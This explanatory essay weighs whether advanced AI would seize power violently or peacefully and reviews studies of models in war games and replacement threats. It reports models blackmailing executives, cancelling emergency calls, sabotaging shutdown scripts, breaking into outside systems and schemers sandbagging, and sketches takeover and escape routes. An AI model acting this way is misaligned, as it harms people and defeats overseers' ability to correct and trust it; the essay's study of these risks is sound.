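RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Humans seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

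The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors. The team couldn't rule out extinction through disease or climate change. The size of the human population alone makes killing everyone difficult. If a disaster killed 99.99 per cent of people, more than 800,000 would still be alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

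He says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans for long enough, and keep operating after human society collapsed. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, but he doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development.

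The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

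This is a strong objection to dismissing the risk on the basis of RAND's result. Survivors in remote places are a serious obstacle for an AI that has to finish quickly, but much less of one for an AI that has centuries to look for them and faces no organised resistance. The Dutch surrendered because they thought further resistance was pointless, and an AI that could convince people of the same thing would have much less reason to kill for power. Surrendering didn't keep the Dutch safe, though, since the occupiers went on to kill many more people than the bombing had.

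Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. That finding covers the three threats they examined, not the industrial expansion that worries Greenblatt, in which an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable without wanting to exterminate people. An AI that expanded on that scale wouldn't have to search for isolated communities, because nobody on Earth could survive unless it chose to protect them.

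## Why an advanced AI might choose lawful, cooperative or non-violent means

Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill apply only if a takeover happens. A capable AI might never attempt one. It might do better by earning money through work, or it might gain control so gradually and legally that nobody would call it an attack.

### The case for staying within the law

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues against violent takeover in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He allows that AI systems could be smarter than humans, good at coordinating and indifferent to human values. He still thinks they would usually have better options than violence. Together with points he has made elsewhere, his argument goes like this:

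1. An AI that wants resources can get them lawfully. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the money on whatever it likes, even an enormous number of paperclips.
2. Fighting for the world is wasteful. Everyone whose goals the takeover would frustrate has a reason to fight back, including other AI systems that care nothing for humans.
3. It is also risky. Somebody might expose the plan early, or the AI might lose and be worse off than if it had never tried.
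4. One AI probably won't control everything, and AI systems have no strong reason to unite against humans. Any war for the world would more likely set one mixed group of humans and AI systems against another.
5. AI systems would want a stable legal order, partly because newer systems will surpass them. If the strong could rob the obsolete, today's strongest system would eventually lose everything too.

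The third step is probably the strongest. If a plan needs 50 helpers, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is about 64 per cent. An AI whose only helpers were copies of itself might face a smaller risk, though Barnett thinks copies could still have different interests if each cared about its own fate.

One problem with the first step is that AI systems can't legally own anything today. Another is that if a rival developer can train a system that does the same work, competition will push an AI's pay down towards the cost of running it. AI systems might become very rich as a group while most of them individually have little to lose.

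The losses from war in the second step may seem small compared with what an AI could win. For example, an AI that hoped to expand into space might hardly mind a war that delayed it by fifty years.

For the fourth step, Barnett points to how people already share power. One party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the wealth among individuals, the revenue among companies or the power among countries. Among species, however, humans hold nearly all the power.

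Barnett also argues that if different values were enough to make powerful agents attack, there would have been far more attempts to seize power. His own values differ from almost everyone else's, he points out, and they haven't violently disempowered him. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks different values are enough, but most people have never had an easy way to seize power. In discussing his framework, Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company.

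Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, objects that much of Barnett's argument would also have applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was risky, Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and no single human was in charge. The Neanderthals still died out, and Grunewald thinks this was largely because of what humans did. Barnett accepts that a less capable population sometimes dies out beside a more capable one, but denies that this is the default outcome when the stronger population doesn't share the weaker one's values. That distinction is reasonable, but people can worry about extinction without believing it is the default. The case shows that the risks of fighting may not be enough to keep the peace, but it is little evidence of what law could add, because Neanderthals and humans shared no courts or contracts.

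### Does an easy takeover become less attractive?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, at first thought Barnett was denying that AI systems could take over easily. Barnett said he wasn't, and that an AI might be able to take over the world but still calculate that doing so would leave it one paperclip worse off. Kokotajlo replied that the drawbacks Barnett listed, such as resistance and the risk of failure, were just ways a takeover might not be easy.

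Barnett argued that as a takeover gets easier, its benefits may also shrink, because the AI could do so well by compromising. Even a small downside could then outweigh those benefits. Kokotajlo replied that Barnett and Carlsmith both seemed to picture an AI weighing benefits against downsides, so there had to be some way to translate one framework into the other.

Barnett seems right that, in Carlsmith's terms, the peaceful alternative to takeover improves as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed but destroys some of the world's wealth. The AI gains only if the share it destroys is smaller than the share humans would otherwise have kept.

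| Human share under the law | Share a takeover would destroy | What the AI gets lawfully | What it gets by taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 99.5% | 99% |

Barnett's claim holds in the second and fourth rows, where the AI is already so rich that what humans have left is not worth fighting over, but it fails in the other two. The outcome depends on whether the AI's lawful share grows before the cost of a takeover falls, and no general principle ensures that it will. An AI could gain the ability to defeat humans while it was still legally entitled to nothing.

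An AI might also not have time to get rich. Its developers may soon replace it with a newer system that has different goals, or learn how to align AI systems. A misaligned AI would therefore have to use any temporary lead quickly. Handing over a large share of the world's power peacefully within a few years would be very hard, even if both sides wanted to. If AI systems came to own 95 per cent of all capital but had no political rights, governments would be tempted to confiscate it. If AI systems could vote, one could make a million copies of itself, each with a vote. Barnett considers this a better reason to expect a sudden, violent takeover than the arguments he set out to answer, although he thinks existing institutions may be flexible enough to cope.

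### Would AI systems protect human property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that human property could be safe even when human labour is worthless and people live entirely off their investments. AI systems would have a reason to respect it even if they didn't like people or trade with them, because robbing people would weaken property rights in general, and AI systems would depend on those rights too.

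Barnett compares obsolete humans to people over eighty. Younger people could easily take their savings but don't, partly because they expect to be old themselves. This restraint resembles the way animals give way to more senior ones. An AI that expects newer systems to overtake it might support a similar rule against taking from those who are obsolete.

Suppose an AI could increase its wealth by 5 per cent by taking what people own. The theft would be a mistake if it added about 5 percentage points or more to the risk that a later generation of AI systems would take everything from the AI. If people owned only a thousandth as much as the AI, an extra risk of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to make the theft a mistake. So humans might be safer as they became relatively poorer, provided that AI systems saw robbing humans as a precedent for robbing one another.

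Laws that AI systems keep among themselves might not protect humans. An obsolete AI never becomes a human, so AI systems could agree to protect old AI systems and leave people out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning against superintelligence, points out that humans didn't respect the property rights of the dodo. Humans have also often ignored the property rights of other humans. American slaveholders lived for generations under a legal system that strictly protected their property and treated people as part of it. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, who took the Aboriginal people's land while keeping property law among themselves.

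Barnett answers comparisons with colonialism by arguing that colonists and the people they conquered came from separate societies with separate laws, whereas AI systems would develop inside human institutions and inherit them. If humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, through the same banks and registries, it would be hard to cancel every human claim without casting doubt on the AI systems' claims. But American slavery also existed inside a shared legal system. An obvious line between two groups made it easier to deny rights to one of them, and the line between humans and AI systems would be at least as obvious.

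The elderly also have protections that humans might lack, since they vote and have children who care about them. After communist revolutions, the new governments dispossessed landlords, whose position was closer to the one Barnett describes because they owned a great deal and other people thought they contributed little.

AI systems could also take only part of what people own. Governments tax property, and people still recognize property rights. A tax of 90% of human wealth might preserve the legal order but leave many people unable to survive.

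A single AI with no rivals would have no use for courts. It might keep promises for other reasons, but the fear of setting a precedent wouldn't restrain it. The same applies to a group that could coordinate well enough to divide everything by agreement and enforce the division itself. Barnett expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, so that people could see the danger coming. A sudden jump would be worse, because systems that relied on the law one year might not need it the next. The fear of precedent also wouldn't restrain a generation of AI systems that didn't expect to be surpassed. Earlier generations that saw this coming would have less reason to count on the rule to protect them once they were surpassed.

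An AI might obey the law only until it can safely break it. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework expects that if humans push AI systems towards plans that look harmless, the systems will choose such plans that also give them an advantage. Years of honest trade would then be poor evidence of what an AI would do once breaking the law was safe.

### Reasons to keep people alive and friendly

Until robots can do all the work, an AI needs people to build chips, run power stations and repair what breaks. Killing them would leave it with machines it couldn't maintain. Even an AI that could replace a human skill might find it cheaper to hire people. If it wanted a rare orchid, it might spend less by working out where the flowers probably grew and paying somebody to fetch them than by building robots to search every forest.

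An AI's dependence on human workers is a strong reason for restraint, but it has two gaps. First, the AI needs only particular workers, and perhaps the farmers, doctors and others who support them, who may number far fewer than eight billion. It might also coerce the workers it needs. Second, people may help to end this dependence, since much of the work available to them could be teaching robots to replace them. How long the protection lasts depends on how soon AI systems can run a whole industrial economy on their own, as Mohseni's model of unequal partners also implies.

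Human allies can do things for an AI that workers can't, such as vote, sign contracts, hold office and let it into buildings it has no right to enter. An AI competing with other AI systems might want as many human supporters as possible, and a massacre would drive most of them to its rivals. This reason for restraint would be strongest if Barnett is right that future wars would be fought between mixed groups of humans and AIs. But it protects an AI's own supporters better than the people on the other side, whom the AI might treat as any human army treats an enemy population.

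Some goals also require few resources. An AI that wanted to prove theorems on a modest number of computers could get most of what it wanted without taking anything from anyone. Carlsmith warns that such an AI might still take over for a slight gain if doing so took no effort and carried no risk. But if it faced a real risk of losing the computers it already had, it would have little reason to try.

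### What animals do

According to a broader argument from biology and game theory, powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three peaceful arrangements. They may form a mutualism, in which both benefit. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. Agents may also avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do, or the stronger may ignore the weaker, as people ignore plankton.

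On this view, greater power doesn't make extermination more likely. Technology that could wipe out jellyfish might also make them easier to avoid. Likewise, an AI able to destroy humanity would have better ways to cooperate with people or work around them, so relations between humans and AI would probably follow the usual peaceful pattern.

Most of the species pairs this argument counts barely meet and want different things, so their peaceful relations are weak evidence of how two parties would behave if both wanted the same land and energy. When people wanted land that other animals lived on, they often took it, and they didn't need to hate the animals to do so. The argument includes the concession that indifference has been terrible for many rainforest species. The count also omits species that humans wiped out, which can make coexistence look more common than it has been.

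Greater power could improve all of an AI's options and still change the odds that it chooses violence. Avoiding humans would always mean giving up the resources they use, and better technology wouldn't reduce that loss, but it might make getting rid of people easier. Still, the argument that power improves every option, including peaceful ones, is useful against anyone who assumes that a stronger species must destroy a weaker one. Bees, for example, have benefited from people, who need them for pollination and would find them hard to replace.

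### Property and contracts for AI systems

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make a fuller case for AI property and contract rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and a misaligned AI of moderate power are currently in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither attack than that both do. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down or retraining it so that it can't pursue its goals. For the AI, it means leaving humans permanently unable to interfere. The first number in each cell is the human payoff and the second is the AI's.

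| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both. Without such rights, an AI has no way to make a customer pay, and its owner can take whatever it earns, so the prospect of future trade gives it little reason to keep the peace.

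If trade is worth 25 to each side every week, and each side values a week's trade 1 per cent less than the previous week's, all future trade is worth 2,500. That raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 5,000, so it no longer makes sense. Attacking a hostile opponent still does, because it is worth 1,000 and staying peaceful is worth nothing. Each side would therefore keep the peace only if it thought the chance of an attack by the other was below one in three. Trade makes peace possible here, but people and the AI would still need some reason to trust each other.

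If the AI needed humans less and trade was worth only 10 a week to it, peace would be worth 4,000 and it would attack. One-way dependence doesn't secure peace either. Suppose humans rely so heavily on AI systems that destroying a peaceful one would leave them much poorer, but an AI could still gain by attacking them. Humans would prefer peace, but they would expect an attack and strike first.

The rights would also have to survive human politics. A reader of *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights, asks why people wouldn't pass a law to confiscate the AI systems' wealth. Another replies, from memory, that Salib and Goldstein modelled this and that after 1,661 rounds of trade humans would lose by doing so. The loss would have to come from giving up future trade, since people would keep their past profits either way. A government that expected to lose the next election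 might give little weight to that future trade.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* describes how refusing AIs rights could push them toward escape. An AI that wants more autonomy might try to escape, or it might openly ask for the right to own property. People would probably see either as a sign of dangerous goals and tighten their controls. If asking openly gets a system retrained, other systems have a reason to stay quiet and try to escape. But people can't be expected to ignore a sign of danger just because it came as a polite request, and some requests would come from systems that planned to use their freedom against humans.

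Assadi concedes that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had. He thinks property gives AIs with other goals a stake in the system that a revolution would put at risk. Property would also give an AI money for computers, allies and lawyers, so humans would have financed their opponent if it later decided to fight. Rights seem most likely to help while AI systems have a lot to gain from trade and little chance of winning a conflict. The habit of respecting property might or might not outlast those conditions.

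### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Humans could also make deals directly with AI systems they suspect of having different goals. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests doing this before the systems are powerful. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Humans might want it to admit the pretence, do honest work on safety research and give up trying to escape. In return, they could offer money, computing power, a promise not to delete it, or a share of what humanity later gains.

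An early AI system might find a cooperative deal attractive because it probably can't take over yet, and its developers will soon replace it. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of eventually getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. If it cares only about the average result, it should accept any deal that guarantees it a share above 2 per cent.

It would be difficult for humans to give the AI such a guarantee. If it thought they had only a one in ten chance of keeping their word, they would have to promise it more than 20 per cent. An AI with square-root utility would accept much less, either a guaranteed 0.04 per cent or a promise of 4 per cent that it thought humans had a one in ten chance of keeping.

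A commenter on Carlsmith's framework expects offers of a peaceful alternative to be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with human ones and humans would fail to commit to sharing the future. He also doubts that people could tell whether an AI assigned to help build its successors was really helping. It could deliberately do slightly bad work, collect its reward, and still prepare the way for a system with its own goals.

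The second problem seems harder than the first. Humans can build a record of keeping small promises, for example by paying AI systems to report their own flaws. An AI with nothing to report might invent something, so it would be safer to pay for evidence that people can check. Humans could also put money under the control of someone other than the developer.

Developers might also try to train AI systems to be risk-averse. Risk aversion could greatly raise the chance of success an AI would need before it tried, as the earlier comparison of utility functions showed. It would also let humans offer the AI less in a deal, as in the example above. The training could help even if developers failed to give the AI the right goals.

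A risk-averse AI, though, has more reason to attempt a takeover if the reward for good behaviour is uncertain. With square-root utility, an AI guaranteed 1 per cent of everything would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 10 per cent. If good behaviour instead gave it an even chance of 2 per cent or nothing, the average would be the same but the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. People who wanted to benefit from an AI's caution would therefore have to treat it predictably.

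Developers also could not easily check that the training had worked. They could test how an AI chooses between small sums of money, but they have no safe way to offer it control of the world. A system might turn down every risky bet in training and still accept one when the prize was large enough.

### Losing control, or dying, without a fight

Kokotajlo also argued, against Barnett, that people should worry about more than violence. He gave two deliberately extreme examples. In the first, AI systems invent an ideology as infectious as communism and Christianity combined, and its followers willingly starve to feed the growing robot economy. In the second, AI systems bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution. The AI systems' factories then spread across the ocean floor and boil the oceans, killing everyone except the bribed politicians, whom the AI systems protect.

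Barnett replied that propaganda is very hard to distinguish from honest persuasion in speculative scenarios, and that realistic cases would mostly be morally ambiguous. He counted boiling the oceans as both violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop it. Kokotajlo then changed the example so that the AI systems used legal lobbying, and pointed out that people don't call coal companies violent, although their pollution contributes to floods.

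Kokotajlo has the stronger argument here. If a legal change lets factories make the planet uninhabitable, people die whether or not we call it violence. Barnett had already acknowledged that his argument didn't cover a lawful, peaceful transfer of control. Kokotajlo twice asked him how likely he thought a takeover by misaligned AI was in his lifetime, including gradual, peaceful takeovers, but the exchange ended without an answer. In an earlier outline, Barnett had put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent.

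They also disagree about what would count as a bad outcome. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complains that "disempowerment" is too vague, because it can include a future in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well. In the discussion of Carlsmith's framework, Barnett imagines robots that feel and act exactly as humans do and gradually earn most of the world's wealth. He sees no more reason to object to this than to some group of humans doing the same. But he accepts that a lawful future could be worthless, for instance if AI systems that feel nothing replaced everyone who can feel.

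The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt agrees that such robots should be free to earn money. He thinks people have a special responsibility for what they create, as they would for a nursery of babies they knew would one day run the world. He also worries about what AI systems might do after gaining control peacefully, when people could no longer do much about it. The systems might decide that humans used too many resources, legally reduce their rights, cull their numbers and keep a small population in something like a nature reserve.

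AI systems could come to own almost all wealth without deciding to reduce the human population. Suppose humans and AI systems each own half of the world's wealth. Humans spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, while the AI systems reinvest theirs and grow it by 30 per cent. After twenty years, humans own about 1.4 per cent of the total, but they are more than two and a half times as rich as they were at the start. This illustrates Barnett's point about living well on a small share.

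But suppose food and housing used to take a third of people's income, and AI systems have bid up the price of land and energy so much that food and housing now cost ten times as much. They would cost more than three times people's original income, and people couldn't afford them. Landowners might become very rich by selling their land, but people who had lived on their wages would have nothing to sell and would depend on governments that no longer needed their work or their taxes. Without redistribution, many of them could die even though every transaction was legal.

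Slow displacement leaves more time for a political response than a sudden attack does. People could tax AI wealth, reserve land for themselves or guarantee everyone an income, as long as they still controlled the government and AI systems hadn't persuaded them that such measures were unnecessary. But they might wait until only force seemed likely to work, and then start a preventive war against AI systems that had never broken a law.

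## How current AI systems behave when the stakes are raised

Researchers have started to test how AI systems act when they have a lot to lose, because we can't know this from theory. They put language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, into invented crises. In some experiments, the model plays the leader of a country close to war. In others, it plays an office assistant that learns its company is about to replace it.

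### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Each model played all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

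*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The models weren't consistently more violent than the experts. In the first round they were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets.

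The president's orders in the game put American lives first, the safety of the fleet second and avoiding escalation third. When the researchers included these orders, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models less often chose to hold fire. This is weak evidence, but reminding the models of what they could lose may have made them more aggressive, even though the orders also told them to avoid escalation.

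### Nuclear crises with a deadline

These models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer ones by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then chose what to actually do, without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

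Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. The figure may overstate how often models decided to fire, because it includes all higher levels, two of which are only threats to strike cities. Random accidents could also raise a nuclear-level choice by up to three steps. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

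GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its share of wins rose from zero to three quarters. Claude's behaviour hardly changed, because it usually threatened cities either way. The three all-out wars all happened in games with a deadline, when a model faced certain defeat or a threat to its country's existence.

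The scenarios also differed in what defeat would mean, so it is worth looking at how far GPT-5.2 went in each:

| Scenario | Deadline | What defeat would mean | GPT-5.2's most extreme actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an alliance | None | Allies desert | Nuclear signalling, or a demonstration explosion |
| Shift in world power | None | Decline or continued subordination | From moving nuclear weapons forward to a limited strike |
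| Race for minerals | 15 turns | Loss of technological leadership | One or several tactical strikes |
| Military standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat | Threats against cities, or a final warning |
| Survival of the government | 20 turns | The end of the government and of independence | Several strikes, which an accident once turned into all-out war |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | Annihilation | A final warning, which an accident once turned into all-out war |

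GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated further when defeat would be worse. But it also reached nuclear use every time in the race for minerals, where nothing existential was at stake, so a deadline may be enough to cause that escalation. Knowing which turn is last also removes the fear of later retaliation, which could weaken restraint even if the stakes stayed the same.

The most threatening briefings also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. The first-strike briefing said that success required decisive nuclear action, and the government-survival briefing said that all options had to be considered. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. There were also too few games of each kind to isolate the effect of the stakes.

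No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules of the game may explain some of it. Territory went to whichever side had acted more aggressively that turn, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A leader who conceded fell further behind and didn't get a smaller but safer country in return. The game therefore offered no worthwhile peaceful alternative, and having one should be among the main reasons for restraint.

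Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose effects Payne could follow. Claude was also less honest when its actions were more serious. It did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the action was minor, but in most of its nuclear-level moves it went further than it had said it would. People who learned to trust such a system in minor disputes could therefore badly misjudge what it would do in a serious one.

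### Nuclear advice, one question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, what a named country should do in 76 kinds of crisis. The models could recommend no escalation, conventional force, nuclear force or a threat of either kind of force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Threats were more common, and the model that recommended them most often did so in 22 per cent of its answers.

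Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. If two models each make 20 decisions in a game, with an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, at least one of them will use nuclear weapons in about 55 per cent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. A model that gives one piece of advice has no rival escalating against it and isn't trying to recover from a losing position.

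Jensen and colleagues also tested something close to higher stakes. They added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger, followed by one that raised a large-scale nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, but had no clear effect on the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase might have come from the mention of a nuclear strike rather than the danger to the country.

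The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on whether its survival was at risk. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. When the researchers asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Compared with these variations, the change of a few percentage points when a country's survival is at risk is fairly small.

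### Threatened with replacement

A model that plays a president has nothing of its own at stake, so a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, led by Aengus Lynch, tested more directly how models respond to threats. The study examined what the researchers called agentic misalignment. They had 16 models from several developers handle email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. When the model's goal also clashed with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

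The team then varied the conditions to find the cause. The threat of replacement alone was enough for some models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) emphasises that they attempted blackmail even when the replacement would have the same goals. A clash of goals could also be enough. In another scenario, nobody threatened the model, but the company had changed direction, and models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal. In a later experiment by Gomez, two models acted coercively with neither a clash of goals nor an imminent threat.

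The most informative result is the one in which the replacement shared the AI's goal, because an AI that cared only about that goal should have stepped aside, like the ant queens that give way to their sisters. *Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* proposes that training teaches models to appease people rather than care about them, so a threatened model can switch from appeasing people to coercing them.

That would fit the pattern, but so would a simpler explanation. The models were trained on many stories in which a threatened character fights back, and they may have been continuing one.

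In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped at work in a life-threatening emergency, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models did so in at least some runs. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to lethal violence, and it is worrying that safety training didn't reliably prevent it. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was extremely contrived. The model also had an easy way to let one particular person die, which is very different from planning to kill many.

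Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Anthropic experiments and 18 other studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the risk. They object that the Anthropic experiments gave the model no way to preserve its goal except a harmful act, so the experiments may have measured problem-solving. Some models also explained their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival.

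The objection matters for restraint because a model that can only give up completely or commit blackmail can't show whether it would have preferred a reasonable compromise. The threat was also either present or absent, so the experiments can't show whether a model would go further to avoid a larger loss.

### Newer models and smaller threats

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) repeats the blackmail scenario with two Qwen models that the researchers had trained to believe statements in a marked part of their instructions. The smaller model almost never attempted blackmail. The larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted it in 11 of 60 runs when it had no stated goal, and in 23 of 60 when its main instructions gave it a goal that put results above ethics.

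With the other three goals, the model used blackmail in 19 of 180 runs (about 11 per cent), compared with 18 per cent when it had no goal. So giving this model a goal it could lose didn't make it more likely to use blackmail, but telling it to care less about ethics apparently did. These are not frontier systems, and 60 runs is a small sample, so the result may not hold for the most capable models of 2026.

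Models can also resist a shutdown when very little depends on it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, which asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script. When Palisade told them that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, most resisted less often, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Within the task, it stood to lose only the chance to finish some maths problems, so high stakes probably don't explain its resistance. A habit of removing whatever blocks the task seems a better explanation.

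### Intrusions and pressure in 2026

AI agents have also done harmful things that nobody had scripted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In a run by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to pressure a person who maintained a program's code.

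These acts were unauthorised, and the last was coercive, but none was physically violent. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because the agents were working through computers and had little opportunity for violence.

The agents in the Hugging Face case don't seem to have been desperate either. If METR is right, they broke into another company because they were trying to do well on a test, without any threat to their existence. An AI may cross a serious line even when little is at stake if it doesn't treat that line as important. What a system thinks it is allowed to do could be a better predictor of minor violations than what it stands to lose.

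### Playing a part, or spotting a test

Models learn from human writing, so they may give the answer that fits the story. A model advising North Korea may recommend nuclear threats because people write about North Korea making them. Payne's briefings described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, but he found that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. So models don't act out every role they are given, but they may still be role-playing in a particular scenario.

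The way a choice is presented can also determine whether a model takes part at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two countries in which only one has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. Several of the nine models tested, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike. All nine took part when the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to answer a blunt question about violence is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the same act came up as a step in a task.

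Suspecting that it is being tested could make a model behave better. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The difference is worrying, but it is only a correlation, because whatever made the model think a run was real might also have made blackmail seem more appropriate.

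The Qwen experiment targeted this belief directly by telling the models that the scenario was a real deployment. This made no clear difference to how often they attempted blackmail, but the models had rarely said they suspected a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. The two results are compatible, and we can't infer from either how a more capable model would behave if it were sure that nobody was watching.

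A simulated war between states also differs from a conflict between AI and humans in who bears the loss. In a war game, the model acts for a human government, and that government's people would die. The model might be reckless with an imaginary country but careful about its own future, or the reverse. The blackmail scenarios are closer to a conflict between AI and humans, but they involve one assistant and one executive, and the assistant has no prospect of taking over anything. An AI that chose blackmail there might still avoid a war that would destroy the computers it needed.

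### An experiment that would vary the stakes

A better experiment would keep the scenario the same and change only what the model could lose and what it could keep by behaving well. *PropensityBench* (2025), a partial precedent, puts AI agents under fixed levels of pressure and records whether they use tools that they shouldn't. Wording can easily spoil such a test, though, and in this one different tool names raised the rate of misuse by OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. An experimenter could avoid this problem by changing only a number in the briefing.

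Suppose a model's job is to preserve an archive, and its company decides to delete the records. The model can accept an offer that saves some of them. It can also appeal openly, refuse to help, lie or make threats. Its briefing includes the probability that a threat will work. If a threat works, the model saves every record, and if it fails, the company deletes them all.

The experimenter would vary three things separately:

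- **The size of the loss.** The archive might hold 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records.
- **The value of the peaceful option.** The company's offer might save none of the records, a tenth, half or nine tenths.
- **The deadline.** The company might delete the records today or leave the date open.

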